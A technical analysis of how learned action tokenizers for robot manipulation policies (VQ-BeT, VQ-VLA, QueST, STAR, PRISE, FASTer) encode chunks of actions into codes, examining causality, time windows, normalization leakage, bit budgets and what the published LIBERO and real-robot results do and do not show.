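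One reason for this choice was the real robot's hardware, a low-cost mobile machine that moved imprecisely and strayed from the demonstrated paths within three steps if it didn't take a new observation. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 47 of 60 trials on this robot when it observed after every action, and in none of 30 when it executed three actions at a time. VQ-BeT took about 18 milliseconds per prediction on a workstation, which was fast enough to make a new prediction at every step.

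Mete and colleagues, who developed QueST, retuned VQ-BeT on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, with chunks of 1, 5 and 32 steps. Chunks of 5 steps worked best, and the success rate was about 14 percentage points lower with chunks of 32.

One possible reason is the limited number of bits. If both codebooks keep 16 entries, a chunk gets 8 bits whatever its length. That is 8 bits per step for one action, 1.6 for five actions and 0.25 for 32. Keeping 1.6 bits per step over 32 steps would take about 51 bits, or 13 codes from 16-entry codebooks. More residual levels could supply those bits, but each new code would also describe all 32 steps. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the window, since a longer chunk also requires the policy to predict further ahead from the same observation.

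Short chunks need not waste many bits. In the chain of correlated steps from the previous section, with an allowed error of 0.05, coding five steps jointly takes 1.20 bits per step, compared with 1.00 when coding 32 steps jointly. Short chunks are a bigger problem for the policy, which has to run seven times instead of once to cover 32 steps. Its successive predictions can also disagree, for example when one starts to pass an obstacle on the left and the next turns right.

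MiniVLA, a small VLA from Stanford AI Lab, encodes each chunk as a series of codes with VQ-BeT's residual quantizer, so each code also covers the whole chunk.

### Causal convolutions around a single latent

VQ-VLA keeps the residual codes and replaces the MLP. Wang and colleagues started from OpenVLA, which represents each action as seven binned tokens. Their tokenizer encodes five actions, or 35 numbers, as four codes, each from its own codebook of 256 entries. The four codes take 32 bits, whereas binning the same chunk would take 35 tokens and 280 bits. The policy gives each codebook a separate range of token numbers, so entry 17 is a different token in each codebook. With this tokenizer, the robot's action rate rose from 4.16 to 11.84 actions per second.

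The encoder applies convolutions to the table of time steps and action dimensions. Wang and colleagues chose convolutions because they capture local relationships efficiently and can combine them into longer patterns. Both the encoder and the decoder use causal convolutions.

Each of the four codes describes the whole chunk, not one part of the movement. Wang and colleagues define the encoder's output as a single vector, and the policy's training loss has one term per codebook, with no sum over time. With four codebooks, an encoder that kept two positions in time would produce eight codes per chunk, so four codes mean there is only one latent.

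Making the encoder causal does not reduce the number of actions this latent depends on. Suppose a causal layer computes the running average of five actions with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its outputs are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Each output averages only the current and earlier actions, so the last one averages all five. If the tokenizer keeps only the last output, the code depends on every action in the chunk, as it would with an ordinary average. If it kept only the first output, the decoder would have no information about the last four actions beyond what can be predicted from the first action.

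Each VQ-VLA code can affect the whole chunk even though the decoder is causal. The decoder produces all five steps from a single latent, the sum of four codebook entries, and changing any of the four codes changes that sum. A causal decoder with several latents can produce the early steps without using the later latents.

A VQ-VLA code still covers only a short time. The real robot in Wang and colleagues' tests ran at 20 actions a second, so a five-step chunk lasted a quarter of a second. If the gripper closed too early, someone inspecting the codes could narrow the cause to one chunk and its four codes, but not tell which of the five steps went wrong, because a sudden movement at step 5 could alter the same codes as a change of direction at step 1.

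### How normalization can leak later actions

For an encoder with several latents in time order, causal convolutions are not enough to make the codes causal, because the layers between them matter too. VQ-VLA uses group normalization, which divides a layer's channels (the separate numbers that the network computes at each position) into groups and rescales each group to mean 0 and variance 1:

$$y = \frac{x - \mu_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2 + \epsilon}}$$

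Here $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g^2$ are the mean and variance of group $g$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The standard version computes the mean and variance over all channels in the group and all positions, including all time steps, so a later action affects the values used to normalize every earlier position.

If one channel has the values 0, 2, 0, 2 at four successive steps, its mean and variance are both 1, and the normalized values are −1, 1, −1, 1. Changing the last value from 2 to 6 raises the mean to 2 and the variance to 6, so the normalized values become about −0.82, 0, −0.82, 1.63. The first three outputs change even though their inputs are the same.

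The leak is stronger in short chunks because each step supplies a larger share of the values in every average, 20% in a chunk of five steps and about 3% in a chunk of 32. Distance doesn't limit the leak even when it is small, since the last action influences the first position as directly as the second-to-last. The formula for a convolutional encoder's window counts only kernels and strides, so it does not account for this effect.

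Normalizing each time step separately solves this problem. Layer normalization does this when it averages only over the channels of one step. Batch normalization avoids the problem at run time by using averages stored during training. Group normalization can also be safe if the program treats each time step as a separate example.

Pyramid Flow, a video generator, takes this last approach. Its causal group normalization handles each video frame separately, so it averages over the picture and never over time. *VQ-VLA* models its encoder on Pyramid Flow's autoencoder, and its project page lists Pyramid Flow among the work it builds on. VQ-VLA's normalization leaks information from later steps if it uses ordinary group normalization over the table of steps and dimensions, but not if it kept the frame-by-frame version. The published design specifies 32 groups, which is compatible with both, so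 it doesn't show which one VQ-VLA uses.

Whether the encoder is causal makes no difference to VQ-VLA's codes, because the single latent depends on all five actions anyway. It would matter to anyone who reused the encoder with longer chunks and several latents. If changing the last action in a chunk changes the earlier latents, the encoder isn't causal, whatever padding its convolutions use.

### What VQ-VLA's results compare

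VQ-VLA compares its convolutional tokenizer with an MLP version on two LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. With both tokenizers trained on all of LIBERO, the policy using the convolutional version succeeded in 60.0% of trials on LIBERO-10, a suite of long tasks, and the one using the MLP succeeded in 53.4%. On LIBERO-Goal, the rates were 75.2% and 72.6%. The original OpenVLA reached 51.0% on LIBERO-10 and 75.8% on LIBERO-Goal, the latter above both tokenizers.

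The convolutional network was also larger than the MLP, and the comparison didn't include a version with non-causal convolutions, so the advantage could come from size, convolution or causality.

The largest simulated test was LIBERO-90, a set of 90 short tasks. There the system reached 86.16%, against 73.53% for OpenVLA with binning. Results with the same type of convolutional tokenizer varied enormously with the data on which it trained:

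| Action tokenizer | Training data for the tokenizer | Success on LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|
| Binning (OpenVLA) | None beyond the bin limits | 73.53% |
| VQ-VLA | ManiSkill | 14.38% |
| VQ-VLA | ManiSkill and RLBench | 80.98% |
| VQ-VLA | Open X-Embodiment | 71.93% |
| VQ-VLA | Open X-Embodiment and LIBERO | 86.16% |

ManiSkill and RLBench are collections of simulated tasks, and Open X-Embodiment is a large collection of recordings from real robots. Adding 10,000 sequences from RLBench to 30,000 from ManiSkill raised success by 67 percentage points. The variety of movements seems a more likely cause than the amount of data, which Wang and colleagues credit, because the amount grew by only a third. The best tokenizer was also trained on LIBERO's own movements, unlike the one at 80.98%.

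These differences are far larger than the 13-point lead over binning. The 14% and 86% results both used a causal encoder, so the lead is weak evidence about whether causality helped.

Another experiment compares codes that cover a whole chunk with tokens that cover a single step. Wang and colleagues had OpenVLA generate five binned actions in a row to match VQ-VLA's chunk length. This version had a 66.53% success rate on LIBERO-90, compared with 74.76% for OpenVLA generating one action at a time and 86.61% for VQ-VLA (the last two figures differ slightly from those in the main comparison). On the real robot, it turned a pot upright in 10% of trials, compared with 60% for VQ-VLA, and put a toy into a basket in 0%, compared with 45%.

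The binned version tended to copy its previous action, so the five actions in a chunk came out nearly identical. Pertsch and colleagues had seen the same failure with binned tokens at high sampling rates. In this comparison, the tokens with the shortest windows and spans gave the worst policy, but that may not be the only reason, because binning also needs 35 tokens per chunk where VQ-VLA needs four, and each binned token describes only one dimension. The result is evidence against predicting chunks with per-step binning, but it doesn't show how well a learned code with a bounded window would work.

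On the real robot, VQ-VLA raised the average success rate from 23% to 46.25% on short tasks and from 10% to 40% on two longer ones. Wang and colleagues also compared it with FAST and QueST on two other tasks, using OpenVLA as the policy each time. They fine-tuned the policy on these tasks but not the three tokenizers. VQ-VLA picked up a toy snake in 65% of trials, FAST in 20% and QueST in 10%. When the robot had to put the snake into a drawer, the rates were 20%, 5% and 0%. If each rate comes from 20 trials, as in the main robot tests, the drawer results mean four successes for VQ-VLA, one for FAST and none for QueST.

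Like VQ-VLA, QueST has a causal encoder, so the tokenizers with causal encoders came first and last, with FAST between them. The three also differ in training data, chunk length and number of tokens. Using the tokenizers without further training probably favoured VQ-VLA, which had been trained on a very broad collection of movements.

A test that isolates causality would train the same network twice on the same data, once with all the padding at the start and once with the padding split between the start and the end. In VQ-VLA, both versions would produce four codes for a five-step window, so any difference in success would come from how well the network learned, not from a tighter link between codes and time.

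## QueST: causal convolutions followed by masked attention

QueST produces eight latents in time order, so a causal encoder can give its codes different windows, which is not possible in VQ-VLA because it encodes a chunk as a single latent. Mete and colleagues also trained QueST with and without its causal layers and measured how well the resulting policies performed, a comparison that VQ-VLA lacks.

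QueST stands for Quantized Skill Transformer. Mete and colleagues use "skills" to mean short, reusable pieces of movement, such as reaching for a pot, grasping it or lifting it. Skills vary in length, and a chunk may contain parts of several, so QueST uses a sequence of codes that can divide a chunk in different ways.

### From 32 actions to eight codes

The encoder passes the 32 actions through three causal convolutions with kernel sizes 5, 3 and 3 and strides 2, 2 and 1. The first two shorten the sequence from 32 positions to 16 and then to 8. Two layers of self-attention follow, with a mask that stops each position from using later ones. The encoder outputs eight latents of 256 numbers each. FSQ then replaces each latent with one of 1,000 possible codes, using the levels 8, 5, 5 and 5 from the earlier example.

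Eight such codes hold 8 × log₂ 1,000 = 79.7 bits, or about 2.5 bits per time step. The VQ-BeT baseline in the same experiments had two codebooks of 32 entries each, so it had only 10 bits per chunk.

The encoder takes only actions as input, without camera images or a task description. Mete and colleagues wanted the codes to describe movement alone, so that a code learned while moving a pot could also be used for moving a mug. The codes are also easier to study because only actions can change them.

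### How far back each code reaches

The formula for stacked convolutions gives the widest window that the three layers can produce:

$$R = 1 + (5-1) + (3-1)\times 2 + (3-1)\times 4 = 17 \text{ steps}$$

Each latent nominally stands for four steps, but the convolutions alone give it a window of 17, more than four times as wide. The last layer adds eight of those steps, as many as the other two layers together, even though it doesn't shorten the sequence.

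Masked attention then extends the windows back to the start of the chunk. The first four codes' convolutional windows already reach step 1, so only the other four widen, by 3, 7, 11 and 15 steps.

| Code | Nominal window | Convolutions alone | With masked attention | With masked attention and more padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 1–8 | 1–8 | 1–5 |
| 3 | 9–12 | 1–12 | 1–12 | 1–9 |
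| 4 | 13–16 | 1–16 | 1–16 | 1–13 |
| 5 | 17–20 | 4–20 | 1–20 | 1–17 |
| 6 | 21–24 | 8–24 | 1–24 | 1–21 |
| 7 | 25–28 | 12–28 | 1–28 | 1–25 |
| 8 | 29–32 | 16–32 | 1–32 | 1–29 |

The published settings don't specify the amount of padding, and the last column shows the effect of a different amount. A causal convolution adds zeros before the first action, and the number of zeros determines where each window ends. With 3, 1 and 2 zeros in the three layers, every window ends at the last step of its nominal window, as in the middle columns. A common rule is to add one zero fewer than the kernel size, which gives 4, 2 and 2. The extra zero in the first layer moves every window one step earlier, and the extra zero in the second layer moves it two more steps earlier.

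With this padding, no code depends on actions 30 to 32, so the decoder has to infer them from the earlier ones. That would do little harm on the robot, because the policy executes only the first eight actions of a chunk before predicting a new one. But it would matter to someone inspecting the codes. If the gripper closes at step 8, the first code that can reflect this is the second with the smaller padding and the third with the larger. To find out which padding a trained copy of QueST uses, one could change only action 32 in a few real chunks and check whether the eighth latent changes.

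Mete and colleagues took their causal convolution layers from H-GAP, an earlier system for controlling humanoids. If those layers contain further convolutions, the convolutional windows are wider than 17 steps. For example, one more layer with kernel size 3 after the downsampling would add eight steps. The final windows would stay the same, because masked attention already reaches the start of the chunk and a causal convolution can't reach later actions.

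Normalization over time could have a larger effect, because it would let action 32 influence even the first code, as described for VQ-VLA.

### What would make the encoder local

QueST's encoder is causal but not local, because the eighth code can depend on all the actions before it. The smallest change that could make it local is to limit how far back each latent can attend. Limiting each latent to itself and the two before it is not enough, because the two attention layers together still cover the whole chunk. The table shows how far the window of the eighth code shrinks under stronger changes, assuming the smaller padding.

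| Encoder | Window of the eighth code | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| QueST | 1–32 | 32 |
| Each latent attends to itself and the two before it | 1–32 | 32 |
| Each latent attends to itself and the one before it | 8–32 | 25 |
| No attention | 16–32 | 17 |
| No attention, last kernel reduced to 1 | 24–32 | 9 |
| No attention, kernels 2, 2 and 1 | 29–32 | 4 |

In the last row, each code depends only on its own four actions, and the encoder needs no padding. But eight such codes must repeat any information that neighbouring blocks share. In the earlier chain of correlated steps, this repetition took about a quarter more bits than joint coding, which is a rough estimate of the overhead if the decoder also processes each code separately.

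A decoder that reads all the codes together could reduce this problem, as in the two-step example. QueST has such a decoder, so a local encoder might work well with it. The drawback is that every code could still affect the whole movement.

### A decoder in which every step reads every code

The decoder starts with 32 fixed vectors, each marking one time step in the chunk, and passes them through four transformer layers. In the layers' self-attention, a mask limits each time step to information from itself and earlier steps. In their cross-attention, each time step takes a weighted sum over the codes. A small network then turns each of the 32 vectors into an action.

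Mete and colleagues describe cross-attention as covering all the codes. The mask stops step 5 from using step 6, but step 5 can read the eighth code directly, so every code's span is the whole chunk.

The robot executes eight actions, and with the smaller padding the first two codes are computed from exactly those actions. The policy still has to predict all eight codes before the decoder can produce the first action, because each time step in the decoder can use every code. If each time step could use only the codes up to its own position, the policy could stop after predicting two codes.

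With this restriction, a code would no longer affect earlier steps, but self-attention would still let it affect later steps up to the end of the chunk. A decoder with local spans would also need a limit on how far back self-attention reaches.

Mete and colleagues replaced their decoder with a mirror image of the encoder, which is close to a local decoder. The mirrored decoder uses transposed convolutions, which spread each input over several outputs, and applies the strides in reverse order. These convolutions spread one code over at most 17 steps. But if the decoder also mirrors the encoder's masked attention, a code can affect everything from its own position onwards.

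The policy with the mirrored decoder succeeded in 86.3% of trials on LIBERO-90 (standard error 0.9 points), compared with 88.6% (0.4) for the original. In a few-shot test with only five demonstrations of each new task, it succeeded in 45.4% of trials (2.0), compared with 68.8% (1.7) for the original. Narrower spans came with a loss of about 2 points on familiar tasks and 23 points on new ones.

Mete and colleagues conclude that it is important for the decoder to attend to all the codes. That may be right, but the two decoders also differ in how they compute the actions. An attention decoder can weight a code differently depending on the other codes, whereas a transposed convolution always applies the same weights. Masking only the original decoder's cross-attention would separate the effect of how many codes the decoder can use for each action from the effect of its architecture.

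Mete and colleagues also tried giving the decoder the current camera image and the robot's state along with the codes. The codes could then, in principle, describe a coarse movement that the decoder would adapt to the scene. Success fell to 81.9% on LIBERO-90 and 61.3% in the few-shot test. They suspect that the decoder relied on the observation, so the encoder learned poorer codes. The original design is also easier to inspect, because the same eight codes always decode to the same 32 actions.

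### Removing the causal layers

Mete and colleagues removed the causal restrictions from the encoder alone, the decoder alone, and both. They ran every version with four random seeds, and the table gives success rates with standard errors.

| Encoder | Decoder | LIBERO-90 | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | 88.6 ± 0.4 | 68.8 ± 1.7 |
| Causal | Non-causal | 85.1 ± 1.8 | 61.6 ± 2.5 |
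| Non-causal | Causal | 82.0 ± 1.6 | 58.8 ± 3.0 |
| Non-causal | Non-causal | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 56.1 ± 1.8 |

On LIBERO-90, a causal encoder adds 6.6 points with either decoder. With the causal decoder, this difference is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the few-shot test, the causal encoder adds 10.0 points with the causal decoder and 5.5 with the non-causal one.

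The decoder's effect on LIBERO-90 is less certain. With a causal encoder, the causal decoder adds 3.5 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. With only four seeds, this gain could be chance. The few-shot results also vary between sets of runs. Mete and colleagues list results for individual tasks over nine seeds. In that list, QueST averages 66.7% on the eight tasks they ran with every method, two points below the figure in the table.

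If the decoder's effect is real, the encoder's effect is harder to explain. Removing the mask from the decoder's self-attention doesn't change any code's span, because every time step can already read every code through cross-attention. Any improvement must therefore come from something else, such as easier training. The same may be true of part of the encoder's 6.6 points, since a causal mask restricts what a network can compute, and that restriction may help for reasons unrelated to the dependence on time.

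The choice of quantizer mattered about as much as causality. Replacing FSQ with a learned codebook of nearly the same size reduced the success rate on LIBERO-90 to 81.2%, slightly below the rate with the non-causal encoder.

The ablation reports success rates but not reconstruction errors, so it doesn't show whether the causal encoder improves reconstruction or makes the codes easier for the policy to predict. A non-causal encoder could in principle learn to ignore later actions and produce the same codes, so its lowest possible reconstruction error is no higher than the causal encoder's. If training came close to that minimum, the non-causal codes must have been harder for the policy to predict. If training went badly, the decoded actions may have been worse even when the policy predicted every code correctly. The reconstruction error and the policy's accuracy on the codes would distinguish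 these cases.

The comparison also doesn't include a local encoder. In the non-causal encoder, unmasked attention lets every code depend on all 32 actions, while the causal encoder gives the eight codes windows of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 32 actions. We can't tell whether making all the windows short would raise success further, lower it or leave it unchanged. Later tokenizers apply causal masks between codes that each depend on the whole chunk, and one of them, ActionCodec, reports a contrary finding.

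### The circle and the S

Mete and colleagues explain the encoder's advantage with two paths in a plane. One is an anticlockwise circle. The other is an S that follows the first half of the circle and then bends the other way. A non-causal encoder uses the whole path, so it can give the two paths different codes from the start. A causal encoder has to give both paths the same codes until they separate. The policy could then reuse the codes for this semicircle in other shapes that contain it, such as a C or an infinity sign.

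The argument holds for paths that share a beginning. Suppose two 32-step paths separate after step 16. The first four codes depend only on the first 16 steps, so they are identical for both paths. This follows from the architecture and needs no training, provided that no normalization layer passes information from later actions to earlier codes.

Real demonstrations rarely begin in exactly the same way, but a small difference between two movements changes a code only if it pushes one of the four coordinates across a rounding boundary.

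The argument is weaker when the same motion occurs later in a chunk. If the semicircle takes up steps 17 to 32, codes 5 to 8 describe it, but they also depend on the actions in steps 1 to 16. A semicircle that follows a straight line may therefore get different codes from one that follows a zigzag, and both may differ from the codes for a semicircle at the start. Removing the attention layers would not solve this, because even the eighth code's convolutional window begins at step 16, before the semicircle starts.

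The length of an encoder's window limits how many later codes an earlier action can affect. Suppose an encoder produces one code per step by adding half of the previous action to the current one. At the start of a chunk, it encodes the motion 2, 2, 2 as 2, 3, 3. If the same motion follows an action of 4, the codes are 4, 3, 3. Only the first code changes, because each code depends only on the current action and the one before it. If each code depended on all earlier actions, the difference could persist to the end of the chunk.

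An encoder with a window of four steps and no padding would give a later semicircle the same four codes as an early one, as long as the actions are movements rather than positions and the semicircle starts a multiple of four steps later. Locality guarantees this reuse, which Mete and colleagues describe, but causality alone does not. QueST's encoder might learn to ignore irrelevant earlier actions, but its design doesn't require this. Encoding the same 16 actions after several different beginnings and comparing codes 5 to 8 would show how much the earlier actions affect the codes.

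Even so, shared beginnings may be more useful than they seem. Mete and colleagues cut training chunks from many points in the demonstrations, so a semicircle in the middle of a task also begins some chunk. On the robot, the policy starts a new chunk after every eight actions, so the codes guaranteed to be shared are the ones that describe what the robot is about to do.

The policy faces the same total uncertainty about the rest of the path with either encoder. If a circle and an S are equally likely, choosing between them involves one bit of uncertainty. With a causal encoder, the policy makes this choice at the fifth code, because the first four are the same for both paths, whereas with a non-causal encoder the first code may already depend on it. The causal encoder's advantage would be that a familiar beginning keeps the same codes when the ending is new, so the policy has less to learn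 from a few demonstrations.

The few-shot results are compatible with this, since with a causal decoder, a causal encoder helped more on the new tasks than on the 90 training tasks. The new tasks came from LIBERO-LONG, in which each task joins two tasks from LIBERO-90, so their movements should have been largely familiar. QueST succeeded in 66.0% of trials with the decoder frozen after training on LIBERO-90, and in 68.8% when Mete and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder too. The frozen decoder could evidently turn new sequences of codes into useful movements. But Mete and colleagues didn't repeat the frozen-decoder test with a non-causal encoder, so it doesn't show that causality made the codes reusable.

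Mete and colleagues also plotted the codes from 11 tasks with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat map. Movements of the same kind, such as approaching, picking or placing, ended up near one another even when they came from different tasks. Each point combines all eight code vectors at one moment of an episode, so the map supports the view that similar chunks get similar sequences of codes, but it doesn't show whether a single code has a stable meaning.

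### Downsampling and chunk length

The downsampling factor is the number of time steps per latent. Mete and colleagues varied this factor while keeping the chunk length at 32, and found that four worked best on both LIBERO-90 and the few-shot tasks. The few-shot results were more sensitive to the factor.

The test changes the bit budget along with the nominal window, so it doesn't by itself show that four steps is the natural length of a code. With 1,000 possible codes, a factor of two would give 16 codes and 159 bits per chunk, while a factor of eight would give four codes and 40 bits. Keeping the budget near 80 bits would require about 32 possible codes at a factor of two and about a million at a factor of eight. A larger factor may therefore fail because the codes hold too little information, and a smaller one because the policy has to predict a longer sequence.

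The factor also has little effect on where each code's window starts, because masked attention extends every window back to the start of the chunk. It does change where the windows end. If each window ends at its last nominal step, a factor of eight would let the first code depend on eight actions instead of four.

Varying the chunk length while keeping four steps per latent avoids the problem with bits, because the number of codes grows with the chunk. Mete and colleagues tried chunks of 16, 32, 48 and 64 steps, and success on LIBERO changed by less than 1%. VQ-BeT, which uses the same number of codes for any chunk length, lost about 14 points when its chunk grew from 5 steps to 32. QueST's stability suggests that adding latents as a chunk grows prevents much of this loss. It is weaker evidence of how well QueST encodes the distant parts of a long chunk, since the robot discards most of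 them when it replans.

### A rerun of QueST, and a rival without time positions

*STAR* (Li, Lv et al., 2025) reran QueST as a baseline for a new tokenizer and measured 87.4% on LIBERO-90, with an error of 0.4 points over three seeds, close to the original 88.6%. This confirms QueST's overall performance, but *STAR* did not repeat the causality ablation.

QueST's lead over VQ-BeT on LIBERO-90 was about eight points in Mete and colleagues' results but three in the rerun by Li and colleagues, who measured 84.2% for VQ-BeT. On a real robot, QueST completed four of ten attempts at placing a cube and a toy, and VQ-BeT completed three. In a drawer task that required opening, placing and closing, QueST completed none of ten and VQ-BeT one. Ten attempts per task are too few to rank the two methods.

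STAR returns to the design of VQ-BeT, with one latent per chunk, residual codes and an offset head. Li and colleagues call their policy a causal skill transformer, but "causal" here refers to predicting the residual codes in order from coarse to fine, as it did for VQ-BeT, not to time.

STAR reached 90.8% on LIBERO-90, 3.4 points above the rerun of QueST. On the ten long tasks, STAR reached 88.5% and QueST reached 69.1%. Part of the improvement comes from how STAR trains its codebooks. Ordinary training sends the same gradient to every latent that shares a codebook entry, while STAR rotates the gradient according to the angle between each latent and the entry. In one comparison, all 16 entries of a codebook were used with this method, compared with seven under ordinary training.

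On LIBERO-90, predicting the residual codes one after another mattered more to STAR than the rotation did. Success fell to 86.4%, one point below QueST, when the policy predicted the codes independently, but only to 89.7% when ordinary codebook training replaced the rotation. STAR therefore outperforms QueST with codes that have no separate positions in time. But STAR also has an offset head, so the comparison can't isolate the value of dividing a chunk into several latents.

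## PRISE, FASTer and Coarse-to-Control: dividing time before encoding

Each of QueST's codes nominally represents four steps, but overlapping convolutions and masked attention make most of the codes depend on many more. Cutting the movement into separate pieces of time before encoding it limits each code's window more directly. PRISE cuts the movement into single steps and later joins runs of steps that occur often. FASTer and Coarse-to-Control cut a chunk into blocks of several steps, called patches. The pieces don't overlap in any of the three systems, so the codes stay local unless a later layer carries information between pieces.

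### PRISE: one code per step, then merging

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *PRISE*, begin with one code per time step. A network turns the recent camera images, up to and including step $t$, into a vector $z_t$. The quantizer takes this vector together with the action $a_t$ and picks one of ten codebook entries. The decoder also receives $z_t$:

$$c_t = F(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat a_t = \psi(z_t, e_{c_t})$$

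Earlier actions can influence the code indirectly, because past images show their effects. But if we change one recorded action and keep the images fixed, only the code for that action's step can change.

Like FAST, PRISE then applies byte-pair encoding to the demonstrations, each written as a sequence of these codes, and merges the most frequent neighbouring pair first. Suppose that the codes are R, L, D and U for moving right, left, down and up, and G for closing the gripper, and that the training data is three short demonstrations.

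| Demonstration | Codes | Tokens after two merges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R D D G U | R, DDG, U |
| 2 | L D D G | L, DDG |
| 3 | D D U | DD, U |

The pair DD occurs three times, more often than any other, so it becomes a token first. DD followed by G then occurs twice and becomes DDG. DDG covers exactly steps 2 to 4 in the first demonstration, and DD covers steps 1 and 2 in the third. Merging joins codes without recomputing them, so these boundaries stay exact. FAST's merged tokens have no such boundaries, because each coefficient already spans the whole chunk.

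The encoder window of a PRISE token can extend slightly beyond the steps the token covers. To make training targets, Zheng and colleagues label every time step with the longest token that matches the codes from that step onwards. Step 1 of the third demonstration gets DD only because step 3 is U. If step 3 were G, the label would be DDG. The action at step 3 can therefore change a token that covers only steps 1 and 2. This lookahead never exceeds the length of the longest token in the vocabulary.

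On the robot, the policy picks one token, and the decoder turns its codes into actions one step at a time, using the latest images for each. After the token's last step, the policy picks another. In a swap test with recorded images, replacing a token with another of the same length changes only the steps it covers. On a moving robot, the swap also affects later steps, because a different action changes the camera images that follow. Someone investigating an early gripper closure could still look up which token was active at that step, and which code within it.

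### What the images and the merging cost

Choosing one of ten codes at each step conveys only 3.3 bits, very little for seven numbers. The decoder fills in the rest from the images, so a PRISE code doesn't describe a movement by itself. The same code could mean a fast descent when the hand is high above the table and a slow one when it is near a cup. Finding out what a code means would require collecting the images along with the snippets of movement.

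A decoder that receives images may also learn to ignore the code. To counter this, Zheng and colleagues add a second training loss for predicting the next image vector from the code and the current image vector. They measured how much the decoder's output depended on the code by comparing its action distributions for every pair of codes in 5,000 recorded situations. The average divergence was 72.4 with the extra loss and 14.5 without it. Removing the loss also lowered success on new tasks in LIBERO and MetaWorld, another collection of simulated manipulation tasks.

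Merging has a different drawback, because it commits the policy to several codes at once. If the policy picks DDG and the hand is still too high after two steps, the decoder can adjust the third action to the latest image, but the policy can't replace G with another D. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this error grows with token length, and they cap the length when adapting the policy to new tasks.

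Merging also depends on exact repetition. If two codes both meant "down", there would be eight ways to write three downward steps, and each would be rarer than DDD is when only one code means "down". A larger codebook can describe each action more accurately, but it makes long tokens harder to find. Zheng and colleagues found that tokens became shorter when they raised the number of codes from 10 to 40, and that the advantage of merging shrank at 40 and 50 codes.

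With 10 codes and a vocabulary of 200 tokens, PRISE outperformed ACT, a policy that predicts chunks of continuous actions, on LIBERO-90. With only five demonstrations of each of eight new LIBERO tasks, PRISE improved average success by 9.2% over the best baseline. One of the baselines was PRISE without merging, which has the same codes and decoder, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that merging helped. PRISE also beat the version without merging by a wide margin on five new MetaWorld tasks.

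Mete and colleagues argue that byte-pair encoding suits text but not robot actions, because new tasks change the distribution of actions and the old merges may no longer fit. In the example above, if a new task needed D L G, none of the merged tokens would match. The policy could still produce the movement, but it would have to choose three single codes instead of one merged token. Zheng and colleagues are similarly concerned that the rarer tokens in a large vocabulary may never be useful in a new task.

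QueST beat every baseline, including PRISE, by at least 14 percentage points on the same eight LIBERO tasks. This gap doesn't show that merging hurt PRISE's performance. Mete and colleagues reran the other baselines but took PRISE's figures from its own paper. Their rerun of ResNet-T, the network on which PRISE's image encoder is based, scored far above the 16.8% originally published for LIBERO-90, so PRISE might also have scored higher if rerun. The two systems also differ in their decoders, and QueST did worse when its decoder received images. On MetaWorld's new tasks, all the methods performed about equally well.

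### FASTer: patches that a transformer mixes again

*FASTer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the chunk into patches by cutting time into equal blocks of $h$ steps and grouping action dimensions that measure similar things, so that the gripper's open-or-closed signal doesn't share a patch with the position of the hand. A chunk with $m$ time blocks and $n$ dimension groups becomes $m \times n$ patches.

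This operation works like a convolution whose kernel size and stride are both $h$, so neighbouring patches share no time steps. If the encoder quantized the patches at this point, every code would have a window of exactly $h$ time steps.

The patches enter a network that combines transformer and convolution layers. For example, a chunk for a robot with two arms might have 32 steps and 14 action dimensions. If each patch holds four steps of one dimension, there are 8 × 14 = 112 patches, and one of them holds the four numbers for steps 1 to 4 of the left gripper. An unmasked attention layer replaces that patch with a weighted sum over all 112, including those for the last four steps of the right arm. Further layers reduce the eight time positions to two, and three residual codebooks then turn each latent into three codes. The patch length here is invented, but the two time positions, 14 dimensions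 and three codebooks are the settings that Liu and colleagues used for two arms.

Whether the window covers the whole chunk depends on the attention mask, and Liu and colleagues specify none for the tokenizer. The block-wise causal mask they describe belongs to the policy. They say the tokenizer's transformer has an "adaptive global receptive field", and the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *FASTer*, says the tokenizer captures global dependencies across time and action dimensions. The tokenizer's attention is therefore most likely unmasked, which would give every code an encoder window of 32 steps. The decoder uses the same kinds of layers, so each code's span is probably also the whole chunk.

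For single-arm robots, the mask does not change the window, because the encoder's output has only one position in time for each chunk of 10 or 20 steps. The network has to combine all the patches into that position, whatever their size. The 20-step chunks for LIBERO become 1 × 7 × 3 = 21 codes, each of which can depend on all 20 steps. As in VQ-VLA, a code cannot be tied to a particular moment within its chunk.

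The codes might still be tied to particular action dimensions, since the output keeps seven columns for seven dimensions. Indirect evidence for this comes from FASTer's policy, which predicts seven codes at a time, choosing each without knowing the other six. If the codes depended strongly on one another, this should produce mismatched combinations. But success on LIBERO rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.7%, when Liu and colleagues switched from predicting codes one by one to predicting them in blocks. The images in these tasks may determine the right action well enough to prevent mismatches even if the codes are dependent, so a swap test on single columns would be more convincing.

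### FASTer's accuracy and its bit budget

FASTer reconstructs actions very accurately. Liu and colleagues measure the share of reconstructed actions that lie within a fixed tolerance of the original, which they call the valid reconstruction rate:

$$\mathrm{VRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\lVert \hat a_i - a_i \rVert_1 < \sigma\big)$$

The version trained on the most data was nearly lossless at a tolerance of 0.001, which corresponds to a millimetre of hand position or a thousandth of a radian of rotation. Errors ten times as large make the robot noticeably worse at its tasks. The tokenizers of VQ-VLA and MiniVLA did much worse on this measure, even on the kinds of data they were trained on.

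Part of this advantage comes from a larger bit budget. Each FASTer code is one of 4,096 entries and carries 12 bits, so a 20-step chunk gets 252 bits, or 12.6 per step. VQ-VLA uses 6.4 bits per step and QueST about 2.5. FASTer compresses well in number of tokens, which determines how long a policy takes, but its results don't show that a network that mixes patches needs fewer bits than one that keeps them separate.

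Predicting seven codes per block reduces the number of passes through the policy's action network from 21 to three for a LIBERO chunk. A complete prediction took 112 milliseconds, compared with 197 to 556 for π0-FAST, whose token sequences vary in length. Liu and colleagues also trained five pretrained vision-language models with FAST and with FASTer. All five had higher average success on LIBERO with FASTer, by 1.3 to 17.3 percentage points.

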